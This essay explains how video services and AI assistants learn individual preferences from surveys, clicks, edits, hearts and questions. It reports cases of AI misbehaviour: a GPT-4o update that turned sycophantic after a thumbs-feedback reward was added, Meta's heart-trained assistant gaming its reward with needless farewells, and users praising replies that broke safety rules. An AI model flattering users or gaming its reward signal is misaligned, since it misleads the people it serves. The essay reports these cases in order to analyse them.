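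A proxy model predicts the answer a person would give if asked. Large services now use these models widely. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. It also notes that YouTube trained a model to predict survey responses for everyone.

The service usually starts with its existing ranking model, which predicts behaviour, such as how likely the viewer is to finish, like or skip a video. When a viewer answers a survey, the service stores these predictions with the answer. After collecting thousands of these pairs, it trains a smaller model to predict survey answers from the behavioural predictions.

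Suppose the smaller model uses only two predictions and training produces this formula:

log odds of a favourable answer = −1 + 1 × P(finishes) + 4 × P(likes)

For a comedy clip, the ranking model predicts an 80% chance that the viewer will finish it and a 5% chance that she will press "like". The log odds are −1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 0, so the proxy predicts a 50% chance of a favourable answer. For a documentary, the chances are 40% and 30%, so the log odds are 0.6 and the proxy predicts a 65% chance of a favourable answer. Ranking by the proxy would therefore put the documentary above the clip, reversing the order given by the chance of finishing alone.

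The ranking model has already learned from a huge number of plays, so the few survey answers only have to determine how much each of its predictions should count. The proxy can also score a video that nobody has answered a question about, if the ranking model can predict behaviour towards it. Services calculate this score for every candidate video and combine it with the old ranking, since a viewer might praise a documentary but never start it.

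### Meta's model for Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a proxy model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Meta shows a one-question survey in randomly chosen sessions, asking "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers for sampling and nonresponse, then reduces them to two categories, which simplifies training and removes some of the noise but also loses the difference between a 4 and a 5. The proxy uses the main ranking model's predictions and new features describing the person's behaviour and the video's content.

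Meta compared the proxy with an earlier rule of thumb for identifying people's interests. Meta reported the percentages below, which imply that about 393 of every 1,000 videos matched people's interests. We can use that figure to estimate the counts.

| | Earlier rule | Proxy model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos predicted to match, per 1,000 | 369 | 411 |
| Correct predictions of a match | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
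| Precision (share of predicted matches that were correct) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were correct) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The proxy clearly improves on the earlier rule, but that rule was a weak standard. Predicting "no match" for every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. A more demanding test would compare the proxy with the main ranking model's predictions made without any survey answers, which would show how much the answers contribute. More than a third of the videos that the proxy predicts as matches do not match the person's interests.

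Meta uses the score at two stages. When the system gathers candidate videos, the proxy helps build a profile of each person's interests, so that suitable videos are available to rank. At the final stage, the system moves videos with a high score up modestly and those with a low score down. A service that used the proxy only at the final stage could not recommend a documentary that an earlier stage had left out.

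In a live experiment with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and Meta reports better retention. If the 5.4% is a relative increase from a starting share of 39%, about 41% of ratings were high afterwards. Meta's account does not include margins of error or the length of the experiment.

The gain in retention is consistent with Meta's comparison of question wordings, in which answers about interests barely improved the forecast of who would return the next day. That forecast used one answer about one video, whereas matching every video in a person's feed more closely to her interests could make her slightly more likely to come back.

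### Ranking by likely return

Bakhshi and colleagues built a similar proxy for Meta's question about how likely people were to return. It is a logistic regression, like the two-input example, but with more inputs, including behavioural predictions, recent engagement, details of the video, and signs of negative feedback.

They treated "likely" and "very likely" as favourable, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as unfavourable, and left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. The predicted probability is therefore the chance that an answer is favourable, given that it isn't neutral. Suppose 100 people answer about a video, with 32 favourable answers, 8 unfavourable and 60 neutral. The model would learn a probability of 32 / 40, or 80%, although only 32% of people said they were likely to return. A video that most people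 want more of can therefore get the same score as one that leaves most people indifferent and pleases most of the rest.

With p as the predicted probability, the ranking changes as follows:

if p is above 0.76: new score = old score + α

if p is below 0.38: new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

Between the two thresholds, the score stays the same. If the designers choose α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, videos at 0.77 and 0.99 both gain 0.1. A video at 0.37 loses 0.005, while one at 0.08 loses 0.15.

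Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that people would rate 80% of the videos above it favourably. For the lower threshold, they accepted 60% precision, so people who had an opinion would have rated about two in five of the videos below it favourably. Lowering scores gradually below this threshold limits the harm from these mistakes, because videos just under it lose almost nothing.

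They then ran a 14-day live experiment:

| Measure | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper labels the changes as percentages in the column heading but as percentage points in the caption and text. A percentage is more plausible for sessions per user, which is a count, not a share. It is also more plausible for "not interested" feedback, because a drop of 2.6 percentage points would require people to have used that button at least 2.6% of the time before.

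If the figures are percentages, the system produced about one extra session for every 3,300, with a confidence interval from one in about 1,800 to one in 25,000. That could matter to a company with billions of sessions, but no individual would notice it. The drop in complaints was much larger in relative terms. Some of it may have come from the signs of negative feedback among the proxy's inputs, which the service already had before the survey. To isolate the effect of the survey answers, the experiment would need a third group whose ranking used the same inputs without training on the survey.

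### Training the recommender on predicted answers

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Google researchers Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the predicted answer to train the recommender instead of adjusting its scores afterwards. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make recommendations that earn a high reward over time. Their reward combines observed engagement with predicted satisfaction.

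How a system combines engagement with predicted satisfaction can change what it recommends. Suppose a clip scores 1.0 for engagement and 0.4 for predicted satisfaction, and a documentary scores 0.6 and 0.7. Adding the scores favours the clip, by 1.4 to 1.3, while multiplying them favours the documentary, by 0.42 to 0.40. A system can learn to predict satisfaction from survey answers, but those answers don't determine how much weight to give engagement relative to satisfaction.

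In Google's system, one network both chooses recommendations and predicts survey answers. The two tasks share a numerical description of each person and item, which the network learns mostly from behaviour. Survey answers train only the part that predicts satisfaction, so the small survey sample can't distort the shared description. In live experiments, Christakopoulou and colleagues found that the system led to more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones than a version rewarded only for engagement.

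Kuaishou's researchers object to proxies trained separately and added to the recommender later, because such models adapt slowly to new answers. Their system, EASQ, updates continuously as answers arrive. There are more than 10,000 views for each answer, so behavioural data would dominate ordinary training. EASQ therefore gives the answers their own parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds a correction to a large table of numbers in the network by multiplying two much smaller tables. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers to learn instead of a million.

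This correction is trained on survey answers, and the main model uses the result without changing it. In a further training step, the main model learns to rank videos that people called satisfying above ones they called dissatisfying. When recommending videos, the service needs only the main model's score.

On past data, EASQ put a satisfying video first 47.7% of the time in one part of the platform and 51.1% in another. SAQRec, the earlier system that trains a satisfaction model separately, did so 46.9% and 48.1% of the time when the researchers rebuilt it on the same foundation. In a seven-day live test on 5.1% of the traffic, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the platform and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. The live test compared EASQ with the existing recommender, so it supports using survey answers but doesn't show that EASQ's approach works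 better than training a separate satisfaction model.

EASQ shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people have seen enough to judge. However, the system gets no answers about videos people skip at once. Bakhshi and colleagues also surveyed people about skipped videos, so their proxy could learn from those rejections.

### What average gains can hide

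All these live results come from companies reporting on their own products. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments, and a company has little reason to publish a system that failed. Meta, Google and Kuaishou all report gains, which is somewhat reassuring, but would be more persuasive if we knew how many similar attempts had produced none.

The gains are also averages. A rise of two percentage points in the share of high ratings could mean that everyone is slightly better off, or that a quarter of people gained 11 points and the rest lost 1. Meta says future work includes better serving people with little engagement history and different groups of users.

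Even a company's own researchers may lack the data to check a model's predictions for individuals. TikTok's survey model, described in *USM*, includes a learned description of each user, so in principle it can pick up personal differences. But the researchers rarely had several survey answers from one person, so they could not use answers to test whether the model ranked videos correctly for each user. They used behaviour instead, in the form of likes, shares, dislikes and reports.

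### How behavioural bias returns

A proxy can correct a bias in behaviour if the survey answers show the bias and the inputs distinguish the cases where it occurs. If people often regret videos they finish late at night, and the time of day is an input, training will lower the scores of late-night videos. If two people regret different things but have the same inputs, the proxy can't correct for the difference between them.

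Christakopoulou and colleagues analysed more than two million interactions with survey responses. The median share of an item that people completed rose with their rating, but people who completed the same share often gave very different ratings. A proxy that relied heavily on completion would make the same prediction for many of these people.

Suppose that the ranking model makes identical predictions for 100 viewers who watch a lot of comedy. Ninety of them would give a favourable answer about a clip 80% of the time. The other ten, including our viewer, watch on impulse and would give one only 20% of the time. The best the proxy can do with these inputs is

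0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

Its probabilities are well calibrated for the group, since 74% of the answers would be favourable. But the prediction is far too high for the viewer, and more answers from other people won't improve it.

Unequal exposure can cause a similar error. If the service has seldom shown the viewer documentaries, the ranking model may underestimate her chance of finishing one. The proxy then receives an input that is too low, and the service keeps showing her few documentaries, so it lacks the plays or answers that could correct the mistake. Nonresponse weights don't help because they adjust for who answered, while the error is in the behavioural prediction. The size of such errors probably varies with the type of video. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, several platforms found that the same survey model performed differently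 on different types of content.

The service can use the proxy's prediction as the mean of a prior for the viewer, then update it with her own answers. If the prior carries the same weight as ten answers, the 74% becomes Beta(7.4, 2.6). If she then gives unfavourable answers about three clips, the estimate falls to 7.4 / 13, or 57%. This is still too high, because the Beta prior treats most people as close to the average, whereas the viewers in this example fall into two groups. Under a model that included both groups, she would have an 88% chance of belonging to the smaller one and only a 27% chance of giving a favourable answer. To discover that the groups exist, the service needs several answers each from at least some people. It could therefore learn more by asking a few thousand viewers five questions each than by asking five times as many viewers one question each.

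## Combining signals in AI assistants

A video service can build a proxy model from plays and skips because every screen offers a choice of videos. An AI assistant usually gives one reply at a time, so the user has no options to choose from and often nothing to click. Suppose Ana uses an assistant at work to answer questions and draft emails. The assistant has to learn her preferences from what she does with each reply, what she writes next, and the few opinions she gives.

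### What people do with a reply

Almost everything Ana can do with a reply has more than one explanation:

| Signal | Good sign if | Bad or neutral sign if |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | She is using the text | She is pasting it elsewhere to check it |
| Editing | The draft was worth improving | It missed what she wanted, or the facts have changed |
| Rephrasing a request | The reply helped her see what to ask | The assistant misunderstood her |
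| Abandoning the conversation | She has her answer | She has given up |
| Scrolling | She is reading with interest | She is hunting for one useful line |
| Returning | Earlier replies helped | The problem is still there, or she is in the habit |
| Thumbs up | The reply was correct and useful | It agreed with her |
| Heart | She is delighted | She is ending the chat politely |
| Side-by-side choice | The reply she picked is good | Both were poor |

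A fuller log resolves some of these ambiguities. An assistant built into an email program can record whether Ana sent the draft she copied. If she abandons a conversation, it can check whether she asked the same thing again an hour later.

Thumbs, hearts and side-by-side choices are easier to interpret because they are deliberate judgements, but few people give them. Only 1–3% of users leave feedback such as a thumbs up or down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The other signals are far more common, so much of the recent research tries to interpret them.

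### Follow-up messages

A user's next message often contains an opinion of the assistant's last reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. They sorted negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and how to fix it, and asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

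Most of the replies may still have been good. People who get a good answer often leave without writing anything, so those still writing at the fifth message are more likely to have a problem. This is another form of nonresponse bias, and a service that counted only follow-up messages would underestimate satisfaction.

Praise can mislead too. In the collection where people were mainly testing assistants, the requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality. Many came from people who were trying to make the assistant break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Training on praise alone would reward those replies.

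An assistant also has to recognise feedback. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, it found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Newer models may do better, but some messages are ambiguous even to a careful reader. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for judging programmers' satisfaction from their next message to a coding assistant, and includes the label "cannot judge". If a programmer pastes in a new error message without comment, the last suggestion may have caused the error or may have fixed an earlier one. Under the rules, the message counts as dissatisfaction only if the last suggestion directly caused the error.

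A complaint can show what to change as well as that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues asked a stronger model to rewrite replies that people had complained about, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. They compared the two versions using a reward model, a preference model that scores replies for training or testing. The reward model favoured the version based on the complaint 19% of the time when it was given only the request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Training on such rewrites helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

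Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual tests hide the value of complaints. They planted errors in good replies and asked two models to improve them, with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller. On real conversations, it raised the share from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. In the real cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two versions picked the fixed one just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

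The results from planted errors are more reliable than those from real conversations, where another AI judge assessed whether a reply had fixed the problem and agreed only weakly with a human check. The judge also checked whether the reply addressed the complaint, which favours replies written with access to the complaint.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also separated feedback that should change the answer for everybody from feedback that shouldn't. In one of their examples, a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model classified 48% of the complaints in real conversations as applying to everyone asking the same question. The rest, like the vegan request, are unsuitable for training a shared model but may be well suited to training a personal one. Even so, the request doesn't show whether the person is vegan or is cooking for a vegan guest.

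### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues tested whether an assistant could learn from the way people read. They built a dataset called IFLLM with 1,336 tasks from 59 paid online workers. In each task, a worker asked an assistant at least three questions about a topic, then either rated single replies or compared two replies side by side. Every tenth of a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

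The researchers then predicted which of two replies the worker preferred, using 695 side-by-side comparisons:

| Information in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and replies | about 55% |
| Selected features without mouse data | 60.9% |
| Selected features without gaze data | 62.7% |
| Selected features with both | 64.2% |

Workers tended to spend longer on the reply they preferred and read more of it. Mouse data was most useful for long replies, because workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll, so the pointer roughly followed their eyes. For short replies they could leave the mouse anywhere, and the model relied more on gaze.

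The rise from 55% to 64% is probably a little inflated, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7%. The setting was also unusual, since the workers had two replies in front of them and knew they had to choose the better one. In a smaller test that compared each reply with the previous one, which is closer to an ordinary conversation, accuracy was 63%, against 52% for text alone.

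The study doesn't show that the method can model individuals. Adding markers for the five most active workers didn't help, and Chang and colleagues left the markers out. A marker alone was unlikely to help, because knowing that Ana is the reader doesn't reveal whether she prefers the left or the right reply. The model would have to learn how she reads. If she always reads to the end, finishing a reply means little, but it may mean a lot for Ben, who usually stops after the first paragraph. Learning this would take many comparisons from each of them.

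Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small language models, and an AI judge scored the results out of 10. Training on predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Training on the workers' actual choices raised it by 0.11. This may be because the predictions came with a level of confidence that the training could use, while the choices did not. The judge scored general quality, so a higher score doesn't mean a worker would have preferred the new replies.

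The researchers had their workers' consent, but warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without it. For most assistants, tracking how far users scroll and how long they spend on a reply would be far less intrusive than using a webcam, though users would still need an explanation and a way to refuse.

### Replies that nobody copies

An uncopied reply, like an unwatched programme, isn't necessarily one that the person disliked. How often people copy good replies also varies with the request. Ana might copy most of the good email drafts she gets, but almost never copy a friendly explanation of how pensions work, however much she liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, deal with both problems in a method called ImplicitRM. They treat a copy as the product of two things that the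 log doesn't record:

copied = liked × acts on it

Each term is 1 or 0, so the person copies a reply only if she liked it and was in a position to act on it. The other three combinations of these conditions look the same in the log, as replies that weren't copied.

Let p be the chance that she likes a reply and t the chance that she would act on it. If she copies the reply, the method takes it as certain that she liked it. If she doesn't,

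P(liked, given not copied) = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose Ana likes 60% of both email drafts and explanations, but acts on 70% of drafts and 5% of explanations:

| Reply | Chance of a copy | Chance she liked it, if she didn't copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Email draft | 42% | 31% |
| Explanation | 3% | 59% |

If she doesn't copy a draft, the chance that she liked it falls from 60% to 31%, but the chance that she liked an explanation barely changes when she doesn't copy it.

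ImplicitRM has to estimate p and t from the log. For each reply it calculates w, which is 1 if the person copied it and otherwise the probability in the formula above. It then adjusts p to reduce the average, over all replies, of

−w × log(p) − (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

This is the usual error score for a yes/no prediction, with w in place of the missing answer. The method adjusts t using a similar score. It then computes new values of w from the new p and t, and repeats the process.

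Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions account for:

| Dataset | Counting uncopied replies as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The improvement over counting uncopied replies as disliked was large, especially when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the improvement in R² was about 0.65 when people copied only 10% of the replies they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%. However, the researchers simulated the copying from explicit labels in the datasets rather than observing it.

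Real logs are harder to use because they show only the product of p and t. A 3% copy rate for explanations fits a person who likes 60% of them and acts on 5% of those, but it fits equally well a person who likes 5% and acts on 60% of those. Both cases satisfy the method's objective. ImplicitRM can use patterns across many kinds of reply to choose between them, but those patterns may lead to the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased only if the estimated group probabilities are correct, and these are difficult to estimate.

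The service could estimate p and t by asking people about a small random sample of explanations that nobody copied. If people say they liked 59% of these, then combined with the 3% that people copied, this puts p at about 60% and t at about 5%. The service could then use the copy log with much more confidence, even if it asked no further questions for some time. It should also ask about some copied explanations, because the method assumes that nobody copies an explanation they dislike.

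### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Users of Meta's assistant can give an opinion without being asked by holding a finger on a reply and choosing a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used these "Love reactions" to train the assistant. Choosing a heart is a deliberate act, although the paper calls it implicit feedback, a label that suggests a signal everybody produces in passing. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, and the people who give them may differ from everyone else, as survey respondents do.

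Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The same increase for thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds. But people who already like the assistant may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that replies worth a heart cause people to return.

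Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. Its average predictions for ten versions of the assistant had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. However, the model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes lowered the scores of replies that rightly refused a request.

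The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant, which differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. A live test gave each version at least a million requests:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
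| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye more often, including when nobody was leaving. In one example, it answered a string of nonsense messages with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original did.

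Because hearts are rare, a 28% rise is small in absolute terms. Out of 100,000 replies, about 128 would get a heart instead of 100, while about 2,800 would contain "bye" instead of 720. That is 74 extra replies with a goodbye for each extra heart, although some of the goodbyes would have been appropriate. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A farewell could still earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but probably not in the middle of one.

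### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can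 favour agreeable replies, and so probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose Ana tells the assistant she will resign tonight without another job. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs score has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.86 to 0.68. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering reply does, 1.04 to 0.98. The predictions of Ana's feedback might be perfectly accurate in both cases.

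OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Small live tests went well, but they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared the weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results from users. It later said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

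A thumbs up records how Ana feels when she reads the reply. The assistant could also ask her a week later, once she has seen the consequences, whether the advice was any good. It would get few answers, but they could help show which kinds of thumbs up to discount. A thumbs down is more reliable, since in OpenAI's experience it usually means something went wrong.

### A reward model for each person

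Even without sycophancy, a shared model learns what suits people on average. OpenAI acknowledged in its first account that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default can't capture every preference. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one person prefers formal replies and another casual ones, a shared reward model scores both styles about the same and satisfies neither person.

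To avoid this, several recent methods learn a few qualities from everybody and then estimate how much each person cares about them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one of these, called LoRe, which gives person u the utility

U(reply) = sum over qualities k of (reply's score on k) × (u's weight on k)

The logistic choice formula then turns differences in utility into probabilities. Suppose there are two qualities, brevity and formality. Reply A scores 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for formality, and reply B scores 0.3 and 0.9:

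| | Weight on brevity | Weight on formality | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 66% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.95 | 24% |
| Average weights | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 44% |

The average model slightly favours B, which is wrong for Ana and greatly understates Ben's preference for B. With the personal weights, the service needs to learn only two numbers about each person. In practice, the method learns the qualities from the data, so they may not be as easy to name as "brevity".

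A new user has given no answers yet, so even two numbers can't be estimated for them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, therefore splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations. This is partial pooling again, and Ana would start from the average weights. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses prototypes of typical users to help with new people and noisy histories.

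Other methods differ mainly in how they get from a person's comparisons to a prediction. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares six of them. PAL, PReF and LoRe fit a set of numbers for each person, while VPL trains a network to produce such numbers from her comparisons. GPO gives the model her past comparisons as examples each time it makes a prediction. SynthesizeMe turns her comparisons into a written description of her, then gives it to a language model, which picks the best reply in a knockout tournament.

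All six methods need comparisons from the user, and most assistants have a long record of her messages but few or no comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* could test the six methods on only one of its groups of tasks, because in the others each user had a history but no labelled preferences. An assistant that sometimes offers Ana two drafts and asks which is better would collect the comparisons these methods need.

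### Written profiles

An assistant can also summarise a person's history in words. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) prompts a model to read someone's past messages and list up to five points about how they like the assistant to respond. Ana could read and correct such a list, which she couldn't do with a set of weights.

More information about a person doesn't always improve predictions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding users' profiles to existing reward models made the models worse at picking the reply that suited the user. The profiles held past interactions, and the models had to identify which parts mattered for the current question. For example, if Ana's history is full of short emails to suppliers, a model could wrongly predict that she wants a short answer about her pension.

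The researchers tried adding an intermediate step, in which a planner reads the user's history and lists what that person would look for in an answer to the question. The reward model then judges the replies against this list. They also trained reward models specifically for the task. They describe these as simple baselines, which still fell well short of what the models could do with ideal information about the user. Personal data therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement over a shared model, and a service should always keep the version without a profile for comparison.

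Profiles can also make sycophancy worse. OpenAI reports that memory contributed to sycophancy in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. If Ana's profile records that she likes encouragement, the assistant might soften its tone, but it shouldn't change its view of her plan to resign.

### Learning from edits

When Ana rewrites the assistant's draft, she shows it what she would have preferred. Her edit is like a pairwise judgement in which she wrote one of the options herself. Because she makes the edit to get a better email, the assistant gets this feedback without interrupting her.

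PRELUDE, a framework Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from such edits. The assistant drafts summaries and emails, observes how the person revises them, and tries to reduce the editing that later drafts need. According to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), the best method Gao and colleagues tested retrieved examples from similar contexts and inferred the person's preferences in a separate step before writing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes Gao and colleagues' method CIPHER, which stores what it learns as a written description. The description takes up less space than a collection of old drafts, and the person can read and change it.

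The amount of editing is only a rough guide to how bad a draft was. A user might change one word because the assistant got a client's name wrong, which is serious, or rewrite three paragraphs because a meeting has moved to Thursday, which isn't the assistant's fault. An assistant should set aside edits that correct or update facts before it looks for preferences in the rest.

An assistant also can't assume that a user likes everything she leaves unedited. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) distinguishes strong users, who correct everything that goes against their preferences, from weak users, who correct only some of it each time. Suppose Ana prefers short emails but bothers to shorten a long draft only half the time. She has a one in eight chance of leaving three long drafts in a row unshortened. If the assistant treats her as a strong user, it will infer from the first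 unshortened draft that she doesn't mind length.

In that study a language model played the user, following a hidden list of preferences for each kind of text. Real people may not have a fixed list, and they may get tired of editing and accept a draft they don't much like.

Edits are also limited because they start from the assistant's draft. If every draft opens with a pleasantry and ends with a summary, Ana may tidy both and never reach the structure she would have chosen if she had started from scratch. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* therefore proposes learning from what people write on their own. Asking Ana to write new samples would defeat the purpose of an assistant, but she could let it read emails she has already written.

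### Asking clarifying questions

The assistant can ask Ana about her preferences when the answer matters, but her answer may apply only to the task at hand. If it asks how long an email should be and she says "two lines", she may mean only that email.

Questions are most useful for new users, who have no history of edits. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPE, a method that learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and valuing worked examples. It then asks a new user informative questions and predicts her other preferences from the answers.

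Suppose that half of earlier users wanted detailed explanations, and that 80% of those users wanted worked examples, compared with 30% of the rest. Before the assistant asks Ana anything, the chance that she wants worked examples is 55%. If she says she wants detail, the chance rises to 80%, and if she says she doesn't, it falls to 30%, even though the assistant hasn't mentioned worked examples.

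In tests on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions, CAPE matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for a method trained by reinforcement learning. It also needed fewer interactions, by a factor of between 2.5 and more than 15. The comparison supports CAPE's way of learning preferences over the other method's, but it doesn't measure how much either improves on a single model for all users. If Ana is one of the 20% who want detail but dislike worked examples, the assistant will be wrong about her until she objects or it asks.

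Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, train a model to ask a sensible series of questions. They start with a full user profile, generate questions that its contents would answer, and remove those answers one at a time until little of the profile is left. The model then learns to reverse the process by asking questions that recover the missing parts. They report that it became much better at asking "funnel" questions, which usually move from the general to the specific. An assistant might first ask Ana whether an email is for a colleague or a client, and then how formal it should be.

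### A procedure for one assistant and one user

Edits show the assistant which preferences are worth asking about, and Ana's answers show what the edits meant. For her emails, the assistant could proceed as follows:

1. Observe her edits. Ana has deleted the opening pleasantry from four of the last five drafts to suppliers. The assistant records each draft, her version, the type of recipient and whether she sent it, and leaves out changes of fact such as dates and names.

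2. Propose a preference in one plain sentence: "You seem to prefer supplier emails that start with the request." The edits also fit other explanations, such as a wish for shorter emails or a dislike of one particular phrase, so this is still a guess.

3. Ask her to confirm it, after she has sent the email and not while she is writing. All the evidence comes from suppliers, so more edits of the same kind would never show whether she wants this for colleagues too. The most informative question is therefore about scope. It could offer "yes, for suppliers", "yes, for all emails", "no" and "not sure". If she ignores it, the assistant shouldn't count that as a yes.

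4. Limit the preference to what she confirmed. If she chooses suppliers, the assistant applies it to supplier emails and leaves messages to colleagues, answers to questions and letters of condolence as they were. A preference about style also shouldn't affect which facts the assistant includes or how frankly it warns her of a problem.

5. Let her correct it. The assistant keeps the preference in a list that she can read, change and delete, and mentions it the first few times it applies. If Ana starts adding greetings to supplier emails again, it asks whether the rule is out of date. She might have a new supplier whom she doesn't know well yet, in which case the rule needs an exception and she can keep the rest.

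## Testing whether the model fits the individual

The viewer can't check a preference model made of hundreds of numbers by reading it, as Ana can with her assistant's list of preferences. The service has to test how well the model predicts what the viewer will do or say next. It also has to check the results for individual viewers, because a model that has learned only what most people like can score well on average.

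### Holding out later choices and answers

The simplest test is to fit the model to everything the service recorded before a chosen date, then predict the plays and answers that came after it. Hiding a random tenth of the records would be a weaker test, because two clips from the same evening could end up on opposite sides of the split, and the model could use one to predict the other. The service should choose settings such as the choice scale β on a third stretch of data, so that the test data stays unseen until the final test.

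Later plays and later answers need separate scores, and the held-out answers should come from random questions, not targeted ones.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* gives two examples of how accuracy can mislead, both from tests of LoRe, the method that gives each person weights on a few shared qualities. On one public dataset of people's choices between AI replies, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. The researchers also found a fault in LoRe's published code, which formatted each preferred reply as ordinary text and each rejected reply as a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred reply from the formatting alone. Correcting the fault cut accuracy on held-out choices from about 98% to 59%, no better than a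 general reward model.

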